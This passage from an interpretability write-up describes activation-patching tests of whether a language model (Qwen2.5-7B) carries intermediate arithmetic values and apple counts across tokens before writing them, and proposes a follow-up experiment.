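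Merin's most direct test used problems that the model answered without written steps. If the model had already computed B, it would have to carry the value from B's equation to the answer. Merin replaced the vectors at all five tokens in between, in every layer. If those vectors carried B, the answer should have changed to match the new value. It did so in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88 to 90% when Merin replaced the digit in the equation instead. So the model doesn't seem to carry B separately past its equation. In pairs with different answers, about 8% did switch, so the model may carry a weak early version of the answer.

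For direct answers, this fits the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues. But their claim is about written reasoning, where Merin finds the tests inconclusive.

Counting apples may differ from adding digits in its timing. The model can postpone adding 2 and 3 until it needs the result, but in the partition experiments CountScope detects a number at the end of each partition before the model has written anything. Swapping the partial counts after all the steps were complete changed the total accordingly, which suggests that the total still forms later.

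An experimenter could adapt Merin's test to check this by taking two partitioned lists with different totals and swapping the vectors at every token between the end of the list and the first written count. If Qwen2.5-7B has already formed a total at those tokens and uses it, its final answer should move towards the other list's total even when its written partial counts stay the same.
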